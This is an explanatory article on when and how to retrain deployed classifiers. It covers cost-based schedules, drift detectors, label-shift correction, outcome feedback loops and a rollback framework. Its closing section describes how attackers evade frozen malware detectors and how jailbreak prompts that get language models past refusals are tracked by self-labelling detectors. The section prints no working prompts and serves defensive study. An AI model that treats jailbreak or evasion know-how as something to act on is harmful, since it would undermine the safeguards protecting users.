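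Suppose a batch has 1,000 labelled examples, of which 50 are very close to a query and the rest are far away. If the model misclassifies 10 of the 50, the score is about 10/1,000, or 0.010. CARA then computes the same score for the same query on the batch the model was trained on. If the model misclassifies only 2 of 50 close examples in that batch, the score is 0.002. The difference, 0.008, is the estimated cost of keeping the model for this query, and CARA adds up these differences for all the queries in the batch.

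Subtracting a new model's error rate from the old model's prevents some unnecessary retraining. If covariate shift moves the queries towards a region where the two classes overlap, the old model will make more errors, but so would a new one, and the subtraction cancels these errors out.

The operator then expresses the cost of retraining in the same unit. In an example by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, five seconds of training are worth 150 misclassified queries. The unit is only approximate. In the example with 50 close neighbours, the model's error rate near the query rose from 4% to 20%, but the score rose by only 0.008 because the formula divides by all 1,000 examples. An operator would have to rescale the score before comparing it with a cost in dollars.

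CARA uses past data to choose a retraining rule. It calculates the cost of using each past model on each later batch, then searches for the settings with the lowest total cost. The threshold version retrains when the staleness of the current batch is too high, the cumulative version retrains when the staleness accumulated since the last retraining is too high, and the periodic version retrains at a fixed interval. CARA then applies the chosen settings to new data without adjusting them.

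Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA with random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. Their real datasets covered electricity prices in New South Wales, flight delays, and forest types in Colorado. They tuned CARA on 25 batches and evaluated it on later ones at a range of retraining costs. The table gives each method's average extra cost compared with the best schedule in hindsight:

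| Method | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, cumulative | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| CARA, periodic | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Retrain when one batch's staleness exceeds the retraining cost | 11% | 9% | 26% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| DDM | 157% | 100% | 57% |
| ADWIN | 286% | 86% | 74% |

The drift detectors DDM and ADWIN did badly because they don't factor in the cost of retraining. On the electricity data, ADWIN triggered 20 retrainings on average, while the threshold version of CARA and the best schedule each triggered about 2.4.

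The rule that compares one batch's staleness with the cost of retraining, by contrast, retrains too late, because each retraining benefits every batch until the next one. With the company's figures and one batch a day, this rule would wait 300 days instead of 24.5. In the experiments it retrained less often than the best schedule on every dataset, although on the real data its total cost was close to that of CARA's threshold version.

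On an artificial dataset, the periodic version's cost depended heavily on the queries. The two classes swapped places every ten batches while the inputs moved around. When the queries moved with the data, the periodic version cost 16% more than the best schedule and the threshold version 18% more. When the queries stayed in one place, the threshold version cost 16% more, but the periodic version cost 105% more because it kept retraining at the wrong times.

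The total cost in the table favours CARA because it uses CARA's own staleness score instead of the models' actual errors on the queries. On the forest data, CARA's threshold version averaged 66% accuracy with 17 retrainings, compared with 76% for DDM with 26 and 80% for ADWIN with 43. Retraining less often may still have been the right choice if the retraining cost was high. But the paper's abstract says that CARA was more accurate than the drift detectors on real data, which was true only when the retraining cost was low.

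### Forecasting the performance of future models

Regol and colleagues object that CARA assumes the task stays equally difficult and the data change little. Their alternative, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster, predicts the error rates of the current model and of models that haven't been trained yet.

They describe the trade-off with a cost ratio, α, which is the cost of a retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. For the company with 100,000 predictions a day, a day of nothing but errors would cost $50,000, so α is $6,000/$50,000, or 0.12. The total cost of a schedule is then:

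α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

Keeping the old model for 30 days costs 30 × 0.030 = 0.90. Retraining at the start costs 0.12 + 30 × 0.022 = 0.78 if the new model goes into service immediately. Retraining therefore saves 0.12, or $6,000, which matches the break-even calculation of 30 days at $400 minus the cost of retraining.

The paper also gives a quick test of whether to consider retraining. Let L be the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained one period apart. Over T periods, the best schedule includes at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With eight periods, an α of 0.5 and an L of 1 percentage point, the limit is 8 − √50, or about 0.93. This is below one, so the operator should keep the old model. The test does not catch every case where retraining isn't worthwhile. On one artificial dataset, it ruled out retraining only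 when α was above 0.96, whereas the best schedule in hindsight included no retraining once α reached about 0.5.

The forecaster learns from a short record of past performance. In the main experiments, Regol and colleagues had data from seven earlier periods, which gave them 21 error rates from testing models on different periods' data. They fitted a linear model that predicts a classifier's error rate from when it was trained, when it is tested, the time between the two, and how far the average inputs have recently moved. A simple model suits this record because 21 numbers are far too few to train a large one.

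Each forecast is a probability distribution over possible error rates. At every step, the method adds up the forecasts to get two distributions of total cost up to the end of the planning period, one for retraining now and one for keeping the current model. Both include the cost of expected later decisions. The method picks the option whose distribution has the lower 95th percentile, which is the cost that option has only a 5% chance of exceeding. After each period, it updates its forecasts with the latest results.

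Comparing 95th percentiles is meant to protect against overly optimistic forecasts. It probably has little effect in this version, because the method assigns the same variance to every forecast. The two total costs therefore have a similar spread, and the option with the lower average usually has the lower 95th percentile too. When Regol and colleagues compared medians instead, costs were 0.3% to 4% higher on five datasets and slightly lower on a sixth.

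The researchers tested the method on seven datasets, with eight retraining decisions in each trial. Four datasets contained timestamped records of electricity prices, flight delays, suspicious reviews of hotels and restaurants, and critics' reviews of video games. A fifth contained wildlife photographs, and the other two were artificial. For the photographs, the researchers searched among 188 pretrained image models, and training took two days on four H100 processors, so the computing alone can make retraining expensive.

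The forecaster had the lowest total cost, averaged over a range of cost ratios, on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, flight delays, CARA's threshold version had a 0.5% lower total cost. Compared with the next best method, the forecaster cut total cost by 18% on wildlife photographs, 8% on an artificial dataset with concept drift, and 5% on electricity prices. On the other three datasets where it had the lowest cost, the reduction was under half a percent, which is too small to influence an operator's choice of method.

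On the electricity data, when the cost ratio α was 0.9, the cost of retraining was so high that the best schedule never retrained. The forecaster retrained 0.1 times per trial on average, while ADWIN, which ignores α, retrained once. When α was 0.1, the best schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83% accuracy. The forecaster retrained 2.5 times and reached 75%, and CARA's threshold version retrained 0.3 times and reached 66%. At this lower cost, the forecaster did better than CARA's threshold version but still retrained less than half as often as the best schedule.

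Regol and colleagues tested CARA without the subtraction that adjusts for difficult queries, so the comparison is not entirely fair to CARA. The published version might have done better or worse.

With both methods, an inaccurate cost ratio raised costs only slightly. On the video-game reviews, costs rose by more than 1% only when the assumed α was far from the true one, and overestimating α raised them more than underestimating it. This fits the shallow minimum in the interval table. The payments service Cash App, whose risk team helped develop the forecaster, says in its summary, *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, that an operator needs only a rough cost ratio and some records of past performance to use the forecaster.

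### Fixed schedules and drift alarms

Many operators retrain on a fixed schedule or when an alarm sounds, without estimating costs. Dasari compared these policies in 3,933 simulated deployments. One policy retrained at regular intervals, another when the error rate over the last 200 predictions passed a threshold, and another when ADWIN detected drift. A control group was never retrained.

Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. A new model went into service only after a delay for training and deployment, and no other retraining could start during that delay. The main delays were 11, 105 and 520 predictions, though some runs used 3 or 2,050. The artificial data consisted of 10,000 examples, with drift starting halfway through. Dasari also added artificial drift to records of network intrusions and of loan defaults, in streams of 50,000 examples.

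The other main variable was whether the model stayed frozen between retrainings or learned incrementally from every new example. The table gives the average accuracy after the start of the drift for frozen models on the artificial data:

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
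| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule scored clearly highest under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, the old and new patterns alternated every 1,000 examples, and scheduled retraining coincided with the changes only by luck. Both alarm-based policies scored higher than the fixed schedule there, but the error threshold's 4.1-point lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.14).

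Rankings were similar overall on the real datasets. On network intrusions, the fixed schedule averaged 84.4%, the error threshold 75.8%, ADWIN 71.2%, and models that were never retrained 28.7%. On loan defaults, the fixed schedule only narrowly beat ADWIN, 70.4% to 69.2%. This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial data because each real dataset had only three versions of the data stream, compared with ten for the artificial data.

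The error threshold failed mainly because it triggered retraining too early. With the 11-prediction delay, it used all its allowed retrainings before the drift began. The threshold was 27%, and Dasari had measured a normal error rate of 23.8%. Over 200 predictions, chance alone gives that rate a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal and false alarms were almost inevitable. The result is therefore strong evidence against setting a threshold this close to the normal error rate, but weaker evidence against thresholds in general.

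The effect of delay supports this reading. Under abrupt drift, lengthening the delay from 11 to 520 predictions raised accuracy under the error-threshold policy from 49.3% to 71.7%, about the same as under the fixed schedule. Since a new retraining couldn't start until the last one had finished, the policy wasted fewer retrainings on false alarms and averaged 4.2 after the drift. An operator could get the same benefit without slow deployment by requiring a minimum gap between retrainings.

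ADWIN had the opposite problem. It left most of its retrainings unused, and not only under gradual drift. With the 520-prediction delay, it used 23% of them across all types of drift.

Delay had little effect on the fixed schedule, which lost less than one point under abrupt and gradual drift and 4.9 points under recurring drift. But with 20 retrainings allowed, one was due every 500 predictions, and each took effect only after a delay of 520. Each retraining was therefore still in progress when the next was due, so the policy skipped every other one and made only about 10. A fixed schedule works as planned only if the delay is shorter than the interval between retrainings.

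When the model learned from every new example, the choice of retraining policy made no practical difference. On the artificial data, the three policies averaged between 77.1% and 77.2%, and models that were never fully retrained averaged 77.4%. Dasari made 54 comparisons between policies and counted a difference as practically important if it was over 2 percentage points and large relative to the variation between runs. None of the 54 met this standard, whereas 44 of the 54 comparisons for frozen models did. Incremental updating alone also beat the best policy for frozen models by about 12 points on both the artificial data and the network intrusions, but by only about one point on the loans.

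This result comes from a linear classifier, and full retraining fitted the same kind of model as the incremental updates. A deep network updated one example at a time may behave quite differently from one trained from scratch. The simulation also supplied the correct label immediately after every prediction. A hospital that waits 90 days for its labels would be updating its model with 90-day-old information, and a company that pays $1 per label couldn't afford to label all 100,000 of its daily predictions.

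Dasari also allowed every policy ten retrainings and didn't assign a cost to errors. The study can therefore show which policy uses the ten retrainings best, but not whether all ten are worth their cost.

### When alarms save retrainings

The malware experiments of Berruz Chungata and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion, since models retrained only after a drift alarm were almost as accurate as models retrained constantly. The researchers trained four kinds of classifier to tell one family from another, using 20 pairings of the five largest families in a collection of Android malware. For each of the 80 combinations, they compared five models, for 400 experiments in all: one that never changed, one retrained on every batch, and three that were each retrained when a different detector signalled drift.

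The most successful detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of a set of examples without needing labels. The researchers fitted it to a batch of 50 malware samples and calculated the ratio of samples outside the boundary to samples inside. They then calculated the ratio for the next batch using the same boundary. If the ratio had changed by more than a chosen threshold, they declared drift, retrained the classifier and fitted a new boundary.

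For example, if 5 of 50 samples fall outside the boundary, the ratio is 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 of the next 50 do, the ratio rises to 15/35, or 0.43. With a threshold of 0.2, the change of 0.32 triggers retraining. The detector was also the fastest of the three, because it needs refitting only after an alarm.

A small neural network was most accurate when retrained on every batch, averaging 96.7%, compared with 82.5% without retraining. With the one-class detector, it averaged 94.9% and needed about 65% fewer trainings than when retrained on every batch. With maximum mean discrepancy, described earlier, it averaged 93.8% with about 69% fewer trainings. With the third detector, which looks for changes in how the samples cluster, it averaged 94.8% with about 58% fewer.

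These figures don't contradict the simulations by Dasari, because the two studies define "periodic" differently. In the malware study, periodic retraining means training a new model for every batch, with no limit on the number. Alarms can then reduce the number of retrainings but are unlikely to improve accuracy. Dasari gave schedules and alarms the same number of retrainings, so the schedule could outperform the alarms by spreading them better.

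The malware experiments also made retraining easier than it is in practice. Training labels were available immediately, and new models went into service without delay. The researchers trained each model on part of a batch and tested it on the rest of the same batch, whereas a deployed model must classify later data. They also chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the test data, and they describe the result as an upper bound on performance. Choosing settings this way inflates the figures for constant retraining most, because every model in that group was tested only on the batch used to choose its settings.

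The detectors' settings had a similar advantage. The researchers tried 540 combinations for the one-class detector and based the reported results on those that gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and number of trainings. An operator has to choose settings before seeing the results, and future malware may need different settings from past malware.

The study shows that many of the constant retrainings were unnecessary. It is less clear whether the alarms were responsible for the reduction. Retraining on every third batch without any detector would have avoided about as many trainings as the one-class detector did, but the researchers didn't test this.

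## When retraining is the wrong repair

Even when a classifier's errors are serious enough to justify retraining, retraining may not fix their cause. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises developers to find the precise cause of a decline before choosing between retraining, recalibrating and changing the model's structure. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, likewise treats retraining as an option to consider after an investigation. Depending on the cause, the operator may do better to repair a data feed, adjust the classifier's outputs, wait for labels, or correct labels that the classifier's own decisions have distorted.

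### Broken data feeds

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies in the United States, Britain and New Zealand gives the example of a measurement that switches from miles to kilometres. Suppose a bank's classifier flags card purchases made more than 50 miles from the customer's home. After the switch, it applies the same threshold to kilometres and flags purchases made more than about 31 miles away. The bank can multiply the new values by 0.621, which fixes the problem at once and keeps the old training data usable. If the bank retrains instead, the training window will probably contain both units and the model will fit neither well, and the errors will return if engineers later restore miles.

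Retraining cannot recover information that a fault has destroyed. If every customer's age arrived as zero, as in the earlier example, the new model would learn to ignore age and would continue to ignore it after the fault was fixed.

A fault of this kind hit Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites. It uses a classifier to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and a database query regenerates the list of the classifier's input features every five minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change in database permissions made the query return duplicate rows, which pushed the list over its limit of 200 features. Newer servers returned error pages, while older ones gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many human visitors too. Retraining would not have removed the duplicate rows. Engineers fixed the fault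 by stopping the query and restoring an earlier list.

Cloudflare engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the system kept recovering and failing as good and bad lists alternated. Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance gives a rule of thumb that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. The outage is a counterexample because an engineering mistake caused the abrupt change.

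Automatic checks catch the most obvious faults. Sadeghian and colleagues check whether a feature is stuck at one value, has too many missing entries, or has a mean or variance more than three standard deviations from normal. In their tests, these checks caught 99.9% of the corrupted inputs when random values replaced the real ones. They caught only 0.5% when the researchers changed the units in part of the data and deleted some entries, even though this corruption raised the error rate by 4.1 percentage points. A bank's checks could similarly miss the change if only some of its branches switched to kilometres.

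### Changed class frequencies

Under label shift, a classifier that outputs probabilities needs only a correction for the new class frequencies. Let p(y) be the share of class y in the training data, q(y) its current share, and p(y | x) the classifier's probability for input x. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) × p(y). Multiplying it by q(y)/p(y) therefore replaces the old frequency with the new one, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

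corrected probability of y = (q(y)/p(y)) × p(y | x) / sum over all classes j of (q(j)/p(j)) × p(j | x)

Suppose 20% of the patients in a clinic's training data had influenza, but only 2% of its summer patients do. For a patient with a score of 60%, the influenza term is (0.02/0.20) × 0.60 = 0.06 and the no-influenza term is (0.98/0.80) × 0.40 = 0.49. The corrected probability is 0.06/0.55, or about 11%.

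With two classes, the clinic can get the same decisions by moving the threshold. If it wants to flag patients who are more likely than not to have influenza, it should raise the threshold on the original score from 50% to 92.5%. Neither change alters how the classifier ranks patients, so an operator who always flags the top tenth of scores, as in the study of veterans, would flag the same people. Retraining wouldn't help much either, because under pure label shift the best possible ranking stays the same.

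The clinic can estimate the new frequencies without labels. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a 2002 method by Saerens and colleagues that uses the training frequencies as its first estimate. The method corrects every patient's probability using the current estimate, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Suppose the classifier gives each patient a score of either 60% or 5%, and 15% of summer patients get the higher score. The first average is 13.3%, the second is 9.8%, and the estimates eventually fall to 2%.

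*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) explains an older method, which uses the classifier's known error rates to estimate the current share of patients with influenza. In this example, 81.8% of patients with influenza and 13.6% of the others get the higher score. If 15% of all patients now get that score, the estimated share with influenza is (15 − 13.6)/(81.8 − 13.6), or about 2%.

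Both estimates assume label shift. If the clinic's summer patients are instead a different mix of people and each score is still right, the true share with influenza is 13.3%, and the correction would wrongly cut an accurate score of 60% to 11%. As in the earlier spam example, the two situations look the same in unlabelled data. Testing a random sample of 200 patients would usually show which is true, since about 4 would have influenza under label shift and about 27 if the scores are still right.

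The Saerens method also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 60 of every 100 patients with a score of 60% have influenza. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier must be reasonably accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* reports that, with good calibration, the correction outperformed two methods that retrain the classifier on reweighted examples. But those methods reuse the old labelled data, so the result doesn't show that the correction would beat retraining on plenty of new labels.

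### Too few trustworthy labels

After an abrupt change, an operator may know that a classifier is failing before having enough labels to train a better one. If 2% of transactions are fraudulent, 500 newly labeled transactions will include only about ten frauds, and a model fitted to ten frauds will largely reflect their accidental details. The operator can wait for more labels or pay for them, and have people review doubtful cases in the meantime.

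The first labels to arrive can also be misleading. With the veterans' risk score, the early labels are all positive, so a model retrained on them would have no negative examples. Training only on predictions that are at least 90 days old avoids this.

Waiting for more data can backfire if the data keep changing. Sadeghian and colleagues lengthened their training window from 2,700 to 4,000 examples. On four data streams, this raised the number of correct predictions, net of costs, by 3,120 on average. On two streams of insect-sensor data, it lowered the number by 43,507 on average, because the longer window included more of the changes in those streams.

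### Labels that the classifier has changed

A classifier that guides decisions can distort the data used to retrain it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "outcome feedback loop" for cases where a decision changes the outcome that later becomes a label.

Suppose a hospital's classifier flags intensive-care patients whose risk of death is above 30%. Of 100 patients with the same pattern of test results, 40 would die without extra treatment. The classifier flags all 100, doctors treat them, and only 20 die. The records now show a death rate of 20% for this pattern, so a model retrained on these records will not flag the next 100 such patients, and 40 of them will die. The next retraining will bring the warnings back.

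*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) estimated the size of this effect in a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers varied how often doctors acted on warnings from a model that predicts death, and how well the treatment worked. They then retrained the model on the resulting records and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, at a threshold that still caught 90% of deaths.

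ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. A model that originally left 80 of every 100 survivors unflagged would leave only 49 to 73 unflagged after such a loss. The 9% to 39% range is wide partly because hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model's advice or how much it will help. A new mortality model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was trained after a kidney injury model was already in use. The researchers found no updating method that worked in every setting, and they suggest recording when predictions influence care, because most remedies need that information.

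Successful treatment can also set off a false drift alarm. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated extra treatment for patients whom a published hospital model had flagged. As treatment became more common and more effective, the measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model was still as good at predicting what would happen without the extra treatment. One would expect an AUC that far below chance if doctors saved nearly everyone the model flagged.

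Ansari and colleagues correct for this by adding the prevented outcomes back in:

true precision = observed precision + prevented outcomes / alerts

If a model flags 100 patients, of whom 10 have the bad outcome and another 30 avoid it only because they were treated, the observed precision is 10% but the true precision is 40%. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how many bad outcomes treatment prevented, and any error in that estimate makes the corrected precision wrong too. Hiding the model's warnings for a random group of patients would measure the effect of treatment directly, but this is hard to justify once doctors rely on the warnings.

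Feedback can also make a pessimistic prediction come true. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers a machine that oxygenates the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a transplant patient's chance at 9%, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. After enough such cases, a retrained model puts the chance at 0% for similar patients, even if the machine has improved enough to save some of them.

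A lender learns only whether the applicants it accepts repay, so it has no labels for those it rejects. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on accepted applicants alone can end arbitrarily far from the right model. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay, so the best model accepts everyone. But once the lender gives any positive weight to a trait that only 10% of applicants have, it accepts only those applicants. They all repay, so retraining raises the weight to the highest value allowed. The other 90% never get loans, so they don't produce the labels that would correct the mistake.

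The example is artificial and shows only how bad the problem can get. One remedy is self-labelling, which uses a model's own predictions as labels for some of the rejected applicants. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that inferring labels this way had only modest potential to improve credit scoring, and that correcting how models are evaluated was more promising. Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume a plausible range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and train for the worst case within it. In their lending simulation, the results were close to those with complete labels. A lender can also get real labels by accepting a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, though some of them will default.

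### The Retrain-Alert-Rollback framework

Sadeghian and colleagues combine checks for corrupted data and missing labels in a framework called Retrain-Alert-Rollback. It allows retraining only if three conditions, or gates, hold at the same time:

1. A drift detector such as ADWIN has signalled a change.
2. Labels have arrived for at least 70% of the planned training window. The window starts at the estimated onset of the drift, so that the new model learns only from data after the change.
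3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points from its level before the drift.

If the detector has signalled drift but the second or third gate fails, the framework alerts a person and keeps the current model. With the default window of 2,700 examples and a label delay of 800 predictions, the earliest retraining can start is about 2,690 predictions after drift begins. The third gate measures how much accuracy the old model has lost, which may be more than a new model could recover.

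Each new model then goes through a two-stage trial. In the first stage, it handles one in five inputs until 300 of its predictions have labels. In the second, it handles all inputs until another 600 have labels, while the old model runs in the background for comparison. The framework rolls back to the old model if the new one is less accurate by more than a set margin, does worse than always guessing the most common class, or is receiving corrupted inputs.

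To replace the old model permanently, the new one must also be right in enough of the cases where exactly one of them is right. If the new model is right in a of these cases and the old model in b, then (a − b)/√(a + b) must be at least 1. A split of 55 to 45 is just enough. This is a low bar by statistical standards, since a new model that was only as good as the old one would meet it about 16% of the time.

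Every rollback triggers a hold on retraining. If corrupted inputs caused the rollback, a hard hold blocks retraining until 200 inputs in a row look clean or 5,000 predictions have passed. If a poor trial caused it, a soft hold lasts 1,500 predictions but can end early if accuracy collapses, enough labels are available and the inputs are clean.

Holds on retraining are meant to prevent endless cycles of retraining and rollback without blocking the response to real drift. In the first test, separate holds made no measurable difference compared with a single long one. The researchers then built a stream in which real drift began soon after a data fault ended. The single hold was still blocking retraining when the drift began in all 30 runs, and accuracy was 62.5% with the single hold and 67.0% with separate holds. This shows that separate holds can help when drift follows a fault this closely,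 but the test doesn't show how common such timing is.

### Mixed results on 13 data streams

The main tests used eight real data streams and five with artificial drift or faults. Sadeghian and colleagues scored each policy by its correct predictions minus the costs of retraining, alerts and rollbacks. They measured these costs in wrong predictions, so a cost ratio of 1 means one retraining costs as much as one wrong prediction. The company with $6,000 retrainings and 50-cent errors would have a ratio of 12,000, although its model also makes far more predictions than the models in the tests.

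At a cost ratio of 1, retraining is almost free, and either scheduled retraining or retraining after every ADWIN alarm had the highest score on every stream. At higher ratios, the framework beat both of these policies and a policy of never retraining on four streams:

| Data stream | Cost ratios at which the framework beat all three |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with a temporary fault and then abrupt drift | 41 to 1,013 |
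| Forest types | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest types, with added gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with added abrupt drift | 237 to 961 |

A policy that retrained more often did better below each range, and never retraining did better above it. The four streams with such a range come from only two original datasets, so the evidence is narrower than the number of streams suggests. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five the result depended on which inputs the trial happened to send to the new model.

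A stronger competing method retrained after an alarm only if the expected savings exceeded the cost, a rule much like the break-even condition. At cost ratios of 1 and 10, it beat the framework on 10 of the 13 streams. At a ratio of 100, the framework did better on five.

The framework also lost on the stream designed to show the value of rollback, which contained about 540,000 flights with the hard-to-detect corruption described earlier. In 22 of 30 runs, it rolled back for poor quality after the corruption began. But its score was 25,819 points lower than that of retraining after every alarm, and 23,361 lower than that of scheduled retraining. It beat never retraining by 9,777. One reason is that the second gate let it train on up to 30% fewer labelled examples. The test may also have favoured the other methods because the fault lasted until the end of the stream, so a model that had learned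 the fault was never tested on a repaired feed.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the trial and with it rollback, which happens only during a trial. At a cost ratio of 1, this raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, left one unchanged and lowered one slightly. The framework retrained more often without the trial, so the result could reverse if retraining were expensive.

A safeguard that stops bad models also delays or rejects good ones, so adding more safeguards is not always better. With the default settings, the first stage of the trial lasts about 2,300 predictions, and the old model handles 1,840 of them. If the new model is 5 percentage points more accurate, the delay causes 92 extra errors. If it is 5 points less accurate and would otherwise have stayed in use for 10,000 predictions, stopping it after the first stage prevents 477 errors. On these figures, the trial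 reduces errors only if more than about one in six new models is bad. If the trial also rejects a tenth of the good models, it reduces errors only if more than one in five new models is bad.

These scores count every error equally, so they are a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. Adding the trial to alarm-triggered retraining reduced the worst temporary drop in accuracy on only 6 of the 13 streams, which is weak support for the trial even as a safeguard. The gates are more clearly useful where validating each retrained model takes a lot of work. On the stream with added abrupt drift, the framework retrained twice per run before that drift began, while the method that retrained after every alarm did so 17 times. None of the streams included an attacker, who could make a bad model far more harmful than an ordinary mistake would.

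## Retraining as a defence against attackers who change tactics

Spammers and malware writers deliberately change their methods when a classifier blocks them, which causes drift. Retraining can stop a tactic that works today, but it also gives attackers a reason to look for another.

### Why a fixed classifier is easy to evade

An attacker can keep testing a frozen classifier until a trick gets past it, and the same trick will keep working because the classifier's answers don't change. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware detection, cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners and modify the code until no scanner flags it.

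McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, measured how few attempts this can take. They trained a program to disguise Android malware by adding pieces of harmless apps, which leaves the malware working. They trained it against a stand-in detector, then used it to attack other detectors that returned only a verdict, malicious or benign. All the malware in the test was easy to catch without the disguise. With at most 20 submissions per sample, the program got 78.8% of the malware past the detectors. When the stand-in was the same type of detector as the target, the program succeeded with 96.6% and needed an average of 3.6 submissions.

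Publishing a classifier makes testing even easier for attackers, because they can run a private copy and the operator never sees their failed attempts. When OpenAI released safety classifiers that anyone can download, the AI safety professor David Krueger told Fortune (2025) that this "can help attackers as well as defenders".

### How long a new tactic works

The cycle begins when an attacker finds a tactic that the classifier misses. The tactic keeps working while the operator discovers it, labels examples of it, trains a new model, and tests and releases that model. Then the attacker looks for another tactic. The exposure lasts as long as all the operator's steps combined, so the slowest step matters most.

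Suppose a new wording gets 5,000 spam messages a day past a filter. The operator takes 10 days to notice, 3 days to label examples, 1 day to train a model, and 2 days to test and release it. Over those 16 days, 80,000 messages get through. Noticing the tactic in half the time would stop 25,000 of them, while cutting the training time to an hour would stop fewer than 5,000. If the operator retrains only once a month, the labelled examples also wait about 15 days on average before training starts.

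Defenders can be slow to notice when a spam message evades the filter, because the filter has classified it as good mail and nobody checks it unless a recipient complains.

Shorter exposure also makes attacks harder to sustain. If the spammer needs 8 days to find a new tactic after the old one fails, a 16-day exposure lets spam through on 16 days out of every 24, while a 4-day exposure lets it through on 4 days out of every 12. A spammer who always has the next tactic ready can still get spam through every day, but would need about 91 tactics a year instead of 23.

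*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how long the security company Sangfor takes to update its guardrail, a classifier that screens a language model's inputs and outputs. Updating it by hand used to take 40 to 90 hours of work per threat. An automated system now takes about 16 hours: 2 for people to confirm the threat and collect examples, 5 to generate training data, 3 to check the data, and 6 to train the model. Some rounds need a further 8 hours of training.

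These times exclude the discovery of the threat and the review before release. Ming and colleagues say those two steps now determine how quickly the defence can respond. Sangfor's staff find new tactics through customer feedback, their own test attacks, research papers and security forums. To find harmful topics missing from the guardrail's training data, the system also looks for groups of conversations far from anything in that data. It alerts staff only when a group has at least 30 members, so an attacker who uses a new topic sparingly may go unnoticed for longer.

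### Jailbreak detectors that label their own training data

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied how well detectors keep up with new jailbreaks, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from ten months of 2023.

The benign queries came from real conversations with a chatbot, but most of the jailbreaks simulate what attackers might have sent. The researchers drew 3,000 of them, ten a day, from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. Half the draws favoured prompts with the most votes, and half favoured prompts gaining votes fastest. The other 900 jailbreaks came from online forums and similar sites. The researchers paired nearly every jailbreak with a different harmful request so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

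One study trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and froze it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A second version was retrained every week on the earlier data plus that week's prompts, which it had labelled itself. A third version used the true labels instead, for comparison.

A detector can miss fewer jailbreaks if its operator accepts more false alarms, so the miss rates are comparable only at the same false positive rate, which is the share of benign prompts flagged:

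| Detector | Misses at a 1% false positive rate | Misses at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained, whole test period | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on self-labels, whole test period | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels, whole test period | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Never retrained, last month only | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on self-labels, last month only | 0.3% | 0.3% |

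For every million benign prompts, the 1% false positive rate in one column means 10,000 false alarms, and the 0.1% rate in the other means 1,000. At the lower rate, self-labelling cut misses from about 4% with the frozen detector to 0.3%, without any human labels after the first month. The 4% figure has a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which is smaller than the improvement.

Self-labelling worked much less well when the detector started with one week of labelled data instead of a month. The detector could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, weekly self-labelling cut misses from 4.5% to 2.7%, while retraining on true labels cut them to 0.2%. Self-labelling every two months gave no improvement. At a 1% false positive rate, the self-labelled detectors missed more than the frozen one: 2.5% with weekly retraining and 3.7% with retraining every two months, compared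 with 2.0%. Piet and colleagues ran these versions only once, so the half-point difference between weekly retraining and none could be chance. The pattern is plausible, though, because a weaker detector labels more examples wrongly and then trains on those wrong labels.

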